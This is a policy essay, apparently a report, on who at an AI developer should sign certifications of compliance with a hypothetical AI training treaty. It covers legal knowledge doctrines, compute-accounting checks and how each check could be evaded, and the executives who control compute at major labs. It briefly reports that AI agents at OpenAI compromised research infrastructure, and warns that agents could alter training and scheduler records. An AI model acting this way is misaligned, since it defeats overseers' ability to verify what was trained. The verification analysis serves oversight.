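# Which Officers of an AI Developer Should Sign Treaty Compliance Certifications

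## What a treaty certification would say and who could sign it

A treaty compliance certification is a signed statement in which a company tells its government that it has followed the rules that implement an international agreement. Where false certification is a crime, a signer who knew the statement was false is personally liable, whatever happens to the company. Chemical manufacturers already file declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and an agreement on artificial intelligence could use the same method. If states agreed to limit or report the training of powerful AI systems, each would need to find out what the companies on its territory were doing, and requiring a named person at each company to state it in writing is one of the cheaper ways to do that.

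Deciding who should sign the certification is harder than deciding what it should say. Training an AI model means running a very large number of calculations on specialised chips to adjust the model's parameters, the numerical settings that determine its behaviour. At a large developer, this work can involve many teams, several data centres and chips that belong to other firms. The executive with the authority to sign may never have looked at a training log, and the engineer who keeps the log may have no power to halt training.

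As of early December 2026, no binding agreement between states limits the training of AI models or requires anyone to report it. The United States and China have come closest to discussing such a treaty, though not very close. Their September summit in Washington ended "without a formal AI agreement" (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). It produced a dialogue channel on AI, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), but analysts interviewed for that article thought substantial cooperation was unlikely soon. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) listed two tasks for the planned dialogue, sharing testing methods and creating a direct alert channel for serious incidents.

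The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but this falls short of a reporting duty. On the same trip, President Trump spoke against global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A certification law for AI training is therefore a design question for now, and the best material for it comes from an older treaty and a draft of a new one.

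### Why the duty would come from domestic law

A treaty binds the states that join it, and a company's duties usually come from the laws its own government passes to carry out the treaty. For example, the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, on 25 April 1997, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations*. Congress passed an implementing act in 1998. The Commerce Department published its first rules for industry, which set out what factories had to file, thirty-two months after ratification, on 30 December 1999, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006).

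Those rules also cover ordinary industrial plants that handle certain listed chemicals or a broad class of unlisted organic ones, and the Convention requires annual declarations for each type. Under the filing instructions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Information Regarding Declaration, Reporting, and Advance Notification Requirements*, the "owner, operator, or senior management official" of a facility is responsible for submitting every required document. All three descriptions concern a person's standing or control, and none requires the person to have seen the production figures.

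The same instructions distinguish the person who enters the data from the person who certifies it. A company that wants to file electronically must give the government a list of the employees who may view, edit or submit declarations. An owner, operator or senior manager, called the certifying official, must vouch that each of them has that authority. When one of those employees submits a declaration, the rules treat it as if the certifying official had signed it. The company must tell the government immediately when a listed employee leaves, and should check periodically that the certifying official's job is still appropriate for the role. An AI certificate would raise the same problem, since the person who compiles a list of training runs will rarely be the person who signs it.

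The instructions also set a standard of accuracy that would suit counts of computing work. A plant must give its figures as precisely as it reasonably can with its existing documents, equipment and measurement techniques. If the government later asks for information to check compliance, the plant has 30 working days to respond.

A chemical plant files its declaration with the Treaty Compliance Division, an office inside the Commerce Department. It does not file with the State Department, which by executive order is the United States National Authority, the body that represents the country for the purposes of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Nor does it file with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the treaty's international body in The Hague. The United States makes declarations to that body in its own name. An AI developer's certificate would probably be handled the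 same way. The signer would submit it to his or her own government and answer for it in that country's courts. A foreign inspector who found a false entry would have to raise it with the government, which could then pursue the signer.

The chemical rules attach responsibility to a facility, where the reactor, storage tanks and manager are all on one site. That approach suits AI poorly, because a training run can use chips in someone else's building, and the staff there may not know what the run is for. A certificate for AI has to attach to the company that ordered the run, so someone at its head office would have to sign it rather than a site manager.

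### What there would be to certify

The fullest text of an AI treaty to draw on is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that regards advanced AI as an extinction risk. Under the draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would try to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it can be done safely. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist, and they describe many of their numbers as best guesses. The draft is at the strict end of what states might agree to, but it is useful here because it spells out, article by article, what a government would have to find out from its companies.

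Two definitions matter most. Article II defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters. This includes the first large training of a new model, as well as later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches over settings, provided they change the parameters. The draft measures a run's size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Chips can do this arithmetic in number formats of different precision. The draft counts either the operations actually performed or their equivalent in a common 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot lower its total by using a less precise format.

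Article IV sets rules according to the size of a training run. Runs of up to 10^22 FLOP need no report. Sixteen H100s, the Nvidia chips the draft uses as its standard of measurement, would take about a week to complete a run of that size. The state must report larger runs to the coalition's technical body before they start. Runs above 10^24 FLOP are illegal, as is further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. The advance report must include all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing before training begins. The technical body can clear a set of small changes in advance, but the developer's government must still report each one as it happens. Because of such changes, a description that was accurate when training began can be out of date within a month.

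Article V covers chips. It would require each state to locate every cluster with more computing capacity than sixteen H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, and put it in a declared facility. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, the state would submit a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and connections, with serial numbers where available, and would then update it at least every 90 days. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body had overseen their destruction, and moving chips would require 14 days' notice. The 120-day deadline looks very ambitious compared with the thirty-two months that the chemical rules took. A government could hardly meet it unless its domestic law, including the rules on who signs, were ready before the treaty took effect.

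The limits on research, in Article VIII, are the hardest to turn into a form, because research has no serial numbers and a company could not attach a register of research it has not done. The limits cover new training methods that would significantly raise the abilities of general-purpose AI or sharply cut the computation it needs, ways of training outside monitored facilities, and work on better AI chips. The technical body would classify each restricted activity as either prohibited or controlled, meaning permitted under monitoring. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted so long as it does not advance general abilities.

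All of these duties fall on "each Party", meaning states. Nothing in Articles I to XIV names a company officer who must sign anything. The closest provision is in Article VII, which lists a declaration of workloads by the cluster's operator as one possible way to check how chips are used. But the operator may well be the wrong source, because if a developer rents its chips, the operator could be the cloud company that owns them, which would then be describing a customer's work.

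Article IX requires each state to pass laws that penalise prohibited research, and Article X protects whistleblowers who report, among other things, the "falsification of declarations". Scher and colleagues clearly expect that someone might falsify a declaration, but they leave each state to decide who would make the declarations. Their commentary on Article V cites the American chemical weapons legislation as a precedent for binding private industry through national law.

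### A fictional developer and its certificate

A fictional AI developer has 100,000 chips, some owned and some rented from cloud companies. Its country has joined an agreement that requires developers to report any training run above 10^25 FLOP (a "covered run") before it starts. Every 90 days, the developer sends its government a certificate for the period just ended.

The example deliberately sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, ten times the largest run that the draft by Scher and colleagues would ordinarily allow. It therefore assumes a looser agreement that allows large runs but requires developers to report them, and still bans some kinds of research. The certificate would work much the same way under the draft's thresholds, but it would list more runs, including smaller ones.

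It has three parts.

| Part of the certificate | What the signer affirms | Nearest duty in the draft | One way it could be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run statement | The attached list describes each covered run correctly | Advance reports (Article IV) | A run used far more FLOP than the list shows |
| Chip statement | The register of AI chips that the company owns or rents is complete and correct | Chip register (Article V) | A cluster rented in mid-period is missing |
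| Completeness statement | No other covered run and no prohibited research took place | Training and research limits (Articles IV and VIII) | A team crossed the threshold without telling anyone |

The run statement is the most ordinary of these. An advance report gives an estimate and the certificate records what then happened, so someone can check the list against the logs entry by entry. The chip statement is closer to a stocktake. Purchase records, rental contracts and a physical count should agree, and any discrepancy is specific enough to investigate. For rented chips, a government could also compare the developer's records with the cloud company's.

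The completeness statement is different because it concerns things that are not on any list. An executive who followed only the flagship projects might never hear of a covered run, which could occupy less than a twentieth of the company's capacity for the whole period. Suppose each of the 100,000 chips matches an H100, which performs up to 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit format, and training achieves half of that peak, a rate that Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic. The whole fleet would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 56 hours. Spread over the full 90 days, the same run would need only about 2,600 chips, or about 4,300 at 30 per cent of peak.

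A training run can also become covered after it starts. A team might plan a job at 6 × 10^24 FLOP, find the results promising and keep going. Another might train the same model several times without anyone adding up the total compute. The law would have to define whether the second case counts as one run or several. Whether the signer "knew" about either case is a separate legal question, since criminal law can treat a person who deliberately avoided finding out as having known.

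### Four people who could sign

The chief executive runs the company and answers to its board. Almost everyone whose work the certificate covers reports to the chief executive, directly or through other managers.

The board chair leads the directors, who appoint and can dismiss the chief executive. In many companies the chair has no part in daily operations, but in others the chair is also the chief executive.

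The compute officer is the executive in charge of acquiring and running the company's AI computing capacity, whatever the job title. This person should know where the chips are, but companies differ in whether the same person decides which teams use them.

A treaty compliance officer's main duty would be to ensure that the company keeps to the agreement. No agreement is in force, so the post is hypothetical, and its powers would depend on what the law or the company granted.

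A law could also require more than one of these signatures, or have different people sign different parts of the certificate. Either way, the questions about each candidate are what they know, what they can stop, and whether they can refuse to sign.

Suppose that on day 80 of the period an engineer notices an unreported run that has reached 9 × 10^24 FLOP and is still going. If the signer hears about it and has the authority to halt the run, they can keep the company within the law. Without that authority, they can only warn others and wait. If the run crosses the threshold, the completeness statement is no longer true, and an honest signer has to withhold the signature or report the breach. That is easier for someone who can keep their job after refusing to sign. If the chief executive can immediately replace the signer with someone willing to sign, the government may still receive a certificate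 on day 90, but it will be false.

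## What a signer can know about training runs

The signer may never hear about an unreported run that an engineer finds on day 80. If the run crosses the threshold and the certificate omits it, the signer has committed a crime only if he or she knew the certificate was false. The choice of signer therefore depends partly on what criminal law counts as knowledge and partly on which officers learn which facts about a run.

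### What counts as knowing

Actual knowledge is the simplest case. The signer has read the engineer's message, understands that the run crossed the threshold and signs anyway. Direct proof of a state of mind is rare, so prosecutors usually have to rely on emails, meeting notes and what the signer did next.

Lawmakers can also word the certificate so that the signer claims knowledge after reasonable inquiry. The signer then states that he or she believes the certificate is true and has made the checks a careful person in that job would make. This wording matters because a signer who should have known a fact but did not is negligent, and negligence is not a knowing falsehood. But a signer who certifies an inquiry that he or she never made has made a false statement about his or her own conduct, and would find it hard to plead ignorance of that.

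Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts can treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it. The leading American ruling is the Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a deep fryer made by its French rival SEB and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying, and he failed to find SEB's. When SEB sued, Pentalpha argued that it hadn't known of the patent. The Court ruled against Pentalpha and set two conditions for wilful blindness. The defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable, and must take deliberate action to avoid learning it. Someone who merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk is reckless, which is not enough. The case was civil, but the doctrine came from criminal law,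 and the Congressional Research Service noted in *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) that the ruling could extend to all federal crimes that require knowledge.

These conditions are hard to meet. A signer who hears rumours of a large unlisted run and tells staff to stop sending usage reports probably meets both, but one who has never thought to ask for a usage report probably meets neither, even if that was careless. The Court also cited its 1899 decision in *Spurr v. United States*, which involved something closer to treaty certification. A statute made it a crime for a bank officer to wilfully certify a cheque when the account held too little money, and the justices said that an officer who purposely stayed ignorant of the balance would violate it. The bank officer only had to look up one balance, whereas an AI developer has no single record that would show whether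 an unlisted run took place.

Justice Kennedy, dissenting in the fryer case, argued that wilful blindness is not knowledge, and that judges should not stretch a statute by analogy when the legislature required knowledge. He added that a person can think a fact highly probable and still conclude that it is false. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, similarly counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge unless the person actually believes the fact does not exist. A sincerely optimistic executive might fit that exception. Lawmakers drafting an AI statute could answer Kennedy's objection to judges extending the law by writing wilful blindness into the offence themselves, but they would still have to decide how to treat such an executive.

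### Pooled knowledge and its limits

In law, a company can know more than any one of its employees. Between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer named James McDonough made 31 cash withdrawals of more than $10,000 each from one branch of the Bank of New England. Each time, he handed a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, but this one did not report his withdrawals until shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena. The trial judge told jurors that the bank knew the sum of what all its employees knew through their work. If one employee knew part of the reporting rule and others knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. In *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), Judge Bownes upheld that instruction and the bank's conviction on 31 counts.

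Without some such rule, managers could compartmentalise their staff so that no employee ever understood the offence, as the law review article *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* points out. AI developers have an honest reason to compartmentalise, which is to keep the methods behind a new model secret, but this limits what each person knows in much the same way.

Employees' pooled knowledge is attributed only to the company, not to any individual employee. The Bank of New England was convicted at trial, but the two former head tellers accused of helping it were acquitted. Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, describe a situation very similar to treaty certification. Employee A certifies to a government agency that the company has no conflict of interest with a contractor. Employee B knows of a conflict but has never heard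 of the certification. The company has made a false statement, but neither employee has lied, and even the company may escape criminal liability.

American courts have mostly refused to go further and infer an intent to break the law by combining what several innocent employees knew. *"Collective Knowledge" Rejected* (Crowell & Moring, 2010) reports that a federal appeals court rejected pooled knowledge that year in a civil fraud case against Science Applications International Corporation. In a prosecution of Pacific Gas and Electric, the judge refused to dismiss an indictment based on the actions of the workforce as a whole, but later told the trial jury that it could find wilfulness only if a particular employee had acted wilfully. Nyquist and colleagues argue that even the bank's conviction depended on evidence about one head teller, who had once decided not to report McDonough because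 he was "a good customer". They add that Justice Department officials said in December 2025 that they did not want to hold companies liable for diffuse knowledge, but that courts are still wary of companies that compartmentalise on purpose.

A treaty law that relied on employees' pooled knowledge would never hold the signer liable, and would hold the company liable only some of the time. If only the people who ran the training job know the relevant facts, the signer can file a false certificate without anyone having lied. The signer therefore has to learn those facts before signing.

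### Who holds which fact

The facts about a training run are scattered because different people need different facts for their work. The job scheduler, the software that assigns computing jobs to chips, records how long each job ran. At the fictional developer with 100,000 chips, the facts might be divided as follows.

| Person | Knows first-hand | May not know |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of the run | The model's parameters, the amount of data, changes made midway | What other teams are training |
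| Head of training | Which large runs the company planned, and which models grew out of earlier ones | Jobs that began as tests, or in other departments |
| Keeper of the job scheduler | Which team used how many chips, and for how long | What the code was computing |
| Finance | Chip purchases and rental bills | What the chips were doing |
| Chief executive | The flagship runs, their budgets and the decisions to go ahead | Almost every individual job |

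Some of the evidence is held outside the company. Cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. A cloud company's bills and maintenance records could contradict a developer's own, so an honest signer can use them to check the developer's records.

### Counting one run twice

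Because different people know different facts about a training run, two of them can measure it separately, and a signer who understands neither method can still compare their results.

Suppose the developer has trained a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. The lead of the run can therefore calculate:

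6 × (5 × 10^11 parameters) × (2 × 10^13 tokens) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP

The keeper of the job scheduler needs none of those figures. The records show that 20,000 chips worked on the job for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and the job achieved 40 per cent of that:

20,000 chips × 90 days × 86,400 seconds × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

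The two figures are within 4 per cent of each other. If the lead had reported only half the data, the first figure would have dropped to 3 × 10^25 and the second would not have changed. The lead could hide the difference only if the person who keeps the scheduler also falsified a record.

The weak point in this comparison is the 40 per cent utilisation rate. At 30 per cent the chip records give 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and at 50 per cent they give 7.8 × 10^25. Engineers often calculate this rate by working out from the parameters and the data how many operations the model needed, then dividing by the most the chips could have done. If the person in charge of the scheduler takes that rate from the lead, the two totals will match even if the lead's figures are wrong. The rate therefore has to come from another source, such as earlier runs on the same chips or measurements of electrical power. *Verifying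 International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists estimating a job's best achievable rate and the power it should draw among the problems that still need research. For now the comparison could expose a run twice the stated size, but probably not one that was 10 per cent too large.

An outsider can also misapply the lead's method. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should include only those. A signer who multiplied by the total from a press release would get a number far too high.

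Epoch AI made a similar comparison from outside the company, estimating OpenAI's whole chip fleet from its electrical power and then from its cloud spending. For the end of 2025, the two methods gave the equivalent of 1.74 million and 1.64 million H100 chips, a gap of about 6 per cent. For the end of 2024, they gave 384,000 and 506,000, with the second estimate almost a third higher. Staff with invoices and serial numbers should do better, but the 2024 gap is a reason not to treat any single method as exact.

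### The hours that nobody can explain

Comparing two counts works only for listed runs. To support the completeness statement, the company also has to show that it did not use its computing power for anything undeclared. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate task from checking the declared uses.

The usual proposal for this task is compute accounting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did and lets others check the entries. The data centre then shows that too few chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) are left over for a violation.

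The fictional developer's 100,000 chips provide 216 million chip-hours in a 90-day period. Suppose its records account for 205 million, leaving 11 million, or about 5 per cent. Most of the remainder probably has a harmless explanation, such as idle chips, crashed jobs, repairs or unlabelled experiments. But if all of it went into one run at 40 per cent of peak, that run would total about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold of 10^25. A signer may sincerely believe that there was no other covered run, but could not prove it from these records.

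To rule out a covered run at the same rate, the developer would have to keep unexplained time below about 6.9 million chip-hours, or 3.2 per cent of the total. Even that limit is too high. An H100 can do twice as many operations a second in an 8-bit number format as in a 16-bit one, so the limit falls to about 1.6 per cent under a rule that counts every operation performed, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does. A team could also split a run evenly across two consecutive periods, leaving half the unexplained hours in each.

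For the largest companies, the margin almost disappears. A fleet of 1.74 million H100s would provide about 3.8 billion chip-hours in 90 days, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would need less than 0.2 per cent of them. Epoch AI's two estimates for the end of 2025 differ by 100,000 chips, which is the size of the fictional developer's entire fleet. An agreement that applied this threshold to such a company would require extremely good records or other evidence.

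The explanation given for chip hours can also be wrong. A developer will report much of its fleet as doing inference (running a finished model for users), and a dishonest team could hide training under that label. Scher and Thiergart suggest repeating a sample of the declared work in a data centre that all sides trust, and restricting the flow of data between groups of chips so that each group can answer users but the groups cannot efficiently train a model together. Most of the methods they describe would need years of development. They also warn that several clusters of around 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run, so a signer cannot assume that only the biggest sites matter.

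One practical improvement would be for the signer to state on the certificate how many chip-hours the company could not explain and the largest training run those chip-hours could have supported. Someone could check these figures. They would do little to support the part of the completeness statement that covers prohibited research, because an experiment with a forbidden training method might use very few chips. To certify that part, the signer would have to rely on research plans and conversations with staff.

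### Runs that are hard to count

A developer can build one model from several smaller training runs. Suppose six teams each train a part of a model with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and a seventh team combines the parts. The finished model took at least 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but each of the six team leads can truthfully report that their own run stayed under the threshold. Only someone who adds up the compute from all the runs would know that the model exceeds it.

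McDonough's cheques raised the same kind of problem. The bank argued that no single cheque reached the reporting limit, but the judges looked at the cash handed over, because the regulations defined a transaction as a physical transfer of currency. The Treasury later told banks to add together all a customer's transactions in a day. For AI, the nearest equivalent to the cash is the finished set of parameters. A law could count every training run that contributed to it, provided someone at the company kept a record of which models were derived from which. The head of training is the person most likely to have that record.

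Reinforcement learning raises a different problem because it mixes training with use. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. Producing an attempt takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, since the parameters are not yet being adjusted. If a model with 500 billion parameters writes 10 trillion tokens of attempts, the attempts alone take 10^25 FLOP. Training on a tenth of those tokens adds 3 × 10^24. A lead who counts only the training will report a run well below the threshold, while one who counts both will report 1.3 × 10^25.

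The scheduler may not show whether chips are being used for training, because chips that produce attempts for training do much the same work as chips that answer customers. The draft treaty defines training as any process that optimises an AI's parameters. That definition most naturally includes producing the attempts, but a domestic law would be safer if it included them explicitly. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on the first large training of a model, but they expect that agreements may eventually have to focus on later training or on inference.

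Developers can keep the records a signer needs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports changes in how the company divided its reinforcement learning chips between models. On 7 August 2026 the company tightened security on a model called Astra. Over the next week the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17 per cent, which made up for most of the drop. A signer who received only the total, which barely changed, would have missed a large change in what the company was training.

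### When AI agents launch and watch the runs

The map of who knows what is based on people doing the work, but AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, are doing more of it. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agents' effort for every working day of human labour. Monitoring training runs was one of the uses that had grown notably since January. By October, OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of assignments to monitor training runs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they succeeded without help 46 per cent of the time, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

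Anthropic's model Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). The share was below 1 per cent in February, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own. But Anthropic used Claude to study how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator to rate how automated each task was, so even the company's account of what its staff do is partly second-hand.

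Human reviewers see very little of this activity directly. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August, of which its real-time monitor had blocked about one in every 47,000. Another automated system reviews finished work and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to a person. If an agent extended a training run past the threshold, the signer would be unlikely to hear of it through this review unless the software ranked the transcript among the most serious of the week. The signer might well learn of it sooner from the chip records.

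In the Bank of New England case, the court pooled the knowledge of employees acting within the scope of their jobs. An AI agent is not an employee, and nothing in that decision treats an unread alert from a program as something a person knows. If only agents detected that a run had become too large, a court might find that nobody at the company knew. Lawmakers could narrow this gap by requiring agents' alerts about large runs to go to a named person. Opening an alert would then be evidence of actual knowledge, and ordering the alerts switched off would be evidence of wilful blindness.

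Agents may also be able to interfere with the records. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. If one agent can edit both the training log and the scheduler's records, agreement between the two counts is very weak evidence that they are correct. At least one count should come from a source the agents can't alter, such as a power meter or the cloud company's bill.

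People at OpenAI still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. A senior signer there could know first-hand which large runs the company had approved, what they were for and whether anyone had ordered a halt. The signer would have to rely on other people for the operation counts, and on records that software increasingly compiles to confirm that there were no other runs.

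Outside evaluators could supply some of the information a signer lacks. According to *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would monitor, among other things, how computing power is allocated. Their reports would make it harder for a signer to plead ignorance. If an evaluator had told the signer that a block of unexplained computing hours looked like a training run, signing without investigating would come much closer to wilful blindness.

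## Who controls computing power inside an AI developer

A signer who learns of an unlisted training run still has to get someone to stop it. Suppose the run that an engineer finds on day 80 has reached 9 × 10^24 FLOP and is using 10,000 of the fictional developer's chips at 40 per cent of their peak. It will cross the 10^25 threshold in about 69 hours. The executive who negotiates rental contracts and a committee that allocates chips once a quarter can do little in that time. An engineer with access to the job scheduler could end the run in minutes, but may not have the authority.

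### Four powers over compute

"Control of compute" can mean any of four powers. The times in this table are rough estimates for the fictional developer.

| Power | What the holder decides | How soon it could affect a run already under way |
|---|---|---|
| Buying or renting | How many chips the company will have, and where | Months, unless a rental contract is about to end |
| Dividing | How much capacity goes to research and how much to products | At the next budget review, perhaps weeks away |
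| Assigning | Which project gets which chips | Hours or days |
| Stopping | Whether a particular job keeps running | Minutes |

The person who buys or rents chips deals with suppliers, landlords, power companies and lenders, and does not need to know what the chips will compute. This person can limit next year's runs by refusing a new contract, but that does not affect current ones.

The person who divides capacity among departments works with totals. If that person cut the research department from 60,000 chips to 50,000, the head of research would choose which projects lost chips, and the unlisted run might well continue.

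Whoever assigns chips to projects can also take them away from a team, sometimes quickly, as happened with OpenAI's Astra-class models in August 2026. But this power usually covers only one department. A head of research, for example, may have no say over a run that the product side has started to adapt a model for customers.

Stopping a computing job takes technical access, which is different from authority. A junior engineer on night duty may be able to cancel any job in the company, even if company rules forbid touching the largest ones. The chief executive has authority over every job but probably has no login to the scheduler. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company can also cut the power or the network, although it may not know which job it is ending.

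A cancelled job can also start again. Long training runs often crash, so developers save copies of the model along the way and set the software to restart automatically. To stop a run permanently, someone usually has to cancel the job and also withdraw the team's access to chips.

### OpenAI, 2025 to 2026

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, said in a 2025 interview that top executives split the company's chips between research and products, research leaders divided their share among projects, and a small team reassigned chips from day to day. By his account, at least three groups helped decide how any given chip was used, not counting whoever bought it.

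Brockman himself led OpenAI's purchasing of computing power. *Meet the power broker of the AI age* (Goldman, 2025) reported that he was in charge of a build-out to which OpenAI had committed roughly $1.4 trillion. He had also set up a group called Scaling, which merged engineers from the research and product sides to make sure that OpenAI had enough computing power to train and run its models, and could use it fully. He therefore had influence over both the contracts for computing power and the software that ran on the machines.

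An organisation chart would not have shown this. In the same month, Palazzolo and Muppidi (2025), in *OpenAI*, a chart of the company's leaders, noted that Brockman was not at the very top and spent most of his time writing code. Both descriptions can be true. One former employee told Goldman that when something moved too slowly, Brockman would take it over and work around people if necessary. A regulator trying to learn who could halt a run would learn more from that remark than from the chart, though it is one person's anonymous opinion.

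Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's product side, went on medical leave in April 2026 and stepped down in July. According to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo's Departure* (2026), her duties were divided among Brockman, the chief financial officer and the chief strategy officer, and OpenAI did not plan to replace her. The Next Web reported that Brockman's temporary charge of product strategy had already become permanent. By August he oversaw products, the Scaling group and core infrastructure, while the chief executive, Sam Altman, concentrated on long-term matters, according to The Verge's *OpenAI's executive exodus has one big winner*.

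Research and product teams compete for compute. The Verge describes researchers who say they do not get enough and product managers who say they need all of it. Since the summer, the executive who represents the product side has also run the infrastructure that supplies both. The Verge's list of his departments does not include research, so a serious dispute over the split would presumably still go to Altman.

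The posts below Brockman changed holders even faster. In November 2025 Peter Hoeschele headed the team for Stargate, OpenAI's programme of giant data centres, and reported to Brockman. Sachin Katti, who had come from the chipmaker Intel, took over Stargate in March 2026, and Hoeschele left for Meta during the year. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation to a former xAI executive* that Uday Ruddarraju took charge of both compute and infrastructure on 14 October, while Katti prepared to become an adviser. If a law had required a certificate every 90 days, OpenAI would have filed about four in that time.

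Chris Malone, the head of data centres, reported first to Brockman and then to Katti, and he left in August after seventeen months. TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues* lists three people who took over his work. Ruddarraju led the data centre team, Brent Mayo ran building and delivery, and Spas Lazarov led engineering.

TechRadar also mentions a chief technology officer for computing capacity, whom OpenAI had appointed but would not name. Constantin later reported that this was Ruddarraju, who had held the title since July. So for several weeks, outsiders who followed the company closely thought Ruddarraju and the unnamed officer were two different people. A government could demand the name, but only if it knew the post existed.

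Ruddarraju has a technical background and worked on a training run across 100,000 chips at Elon Musk's company xAI. When he took over from Katti, he told Bloomberg that he would have to spend more time on the commercial side, which Katti had handled. That side includes deals like the one for a planned site in Ohio, where the chipmaker Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion in lease and power payments. An executive who gains the power to buy capacity on this scale may have less time to learn how the existing chips are being used.

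OpenAI may also be changing how it obtains computing capacity. TechRadar cites reports that the company has revived plans to lease whole facilities, after an earlier push to build its own. A lease can put either the tenant or the landlord in charge of the machines, so the contract determines who can physically stop a job. Drafters of a certification law could not assume that a company has the same physical control at every site.

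### Anthropic and Meta

In October 2025, Anthropic assigned its computing power and its largest training runs to different executives. Rahul Patil, who had held the same post at the payments company Stripe, replaced co-founder Sam McCandlish as Anthropic's chief technology officer and became responsible for engineering across products, compute, infrastructure, inference, data science and security. McCandlish became chief architect. He continued to lead pretraining, the first large stage of training a new model, and took on research productivity and the infrastructure for reinforcement learning.

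The chip statement and the run statement would therefore draw on different parts of the company. Patil's organisation would hold most of the records behind the register of chips, and McCandlish's would know most about the largest runs. A later training run could fall under either of them, because McCandlish, as chief architect, oversees infrastructure for reinforcement learning, and Patil, as technology chief, oversees infrastructure in general.

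In 2026, Eric Boyd joined Anthropic from Microsoft as head of infrastructure. He was to build and scale systems for both research and products, according to Fierce Network's *Anthropic snags Microsoft exec as new infrastructure chief*. The announced duties of Boyd, Patil and McCandlish do not include deciding how much computing power research and products each get.

Anthropic was also obtaining chips in more than one way. It planned to spend $50 billion on data centres in the United States, starting in Texas and New York, and had agreed to take several gigawatts of Google's own AI chips from 2027. A head of infrastructure might run the new data centres almost entirely but depend on Google's staff for the Google chips.

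Meta divided the work by time horizon. In January 2026 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced an organisation called Meta Compute (Goldman, 2026, *Why Meta is positioning itself as an AI infrastructure giant*). Santosh Janardhan continued to run the technical architecture, the company's own chips, and the daily work of building and operating its data centres. Daniel Gross would plan how much capacity Meta would need years ahead, where to build it, and how to secure scarce chips and energy. Dina Powell McCormick, the new president and vice chair, would work with governments on financing and deploying data centres.

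All three could plausibly be called heads of compute, and their published duties are mostly to obtain capacity and keep it running. Janardhan comes closest to having the power to stop a job, because his staff operate the buildings. But Zuckerberg did not list choosing which models to train among the duties of any of them. If a law required the head of Meta Compute to certify that no unlisted run had taken place, whoever signed might have to ask the research side what the chips had been used for.

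### The 20 per cent promise

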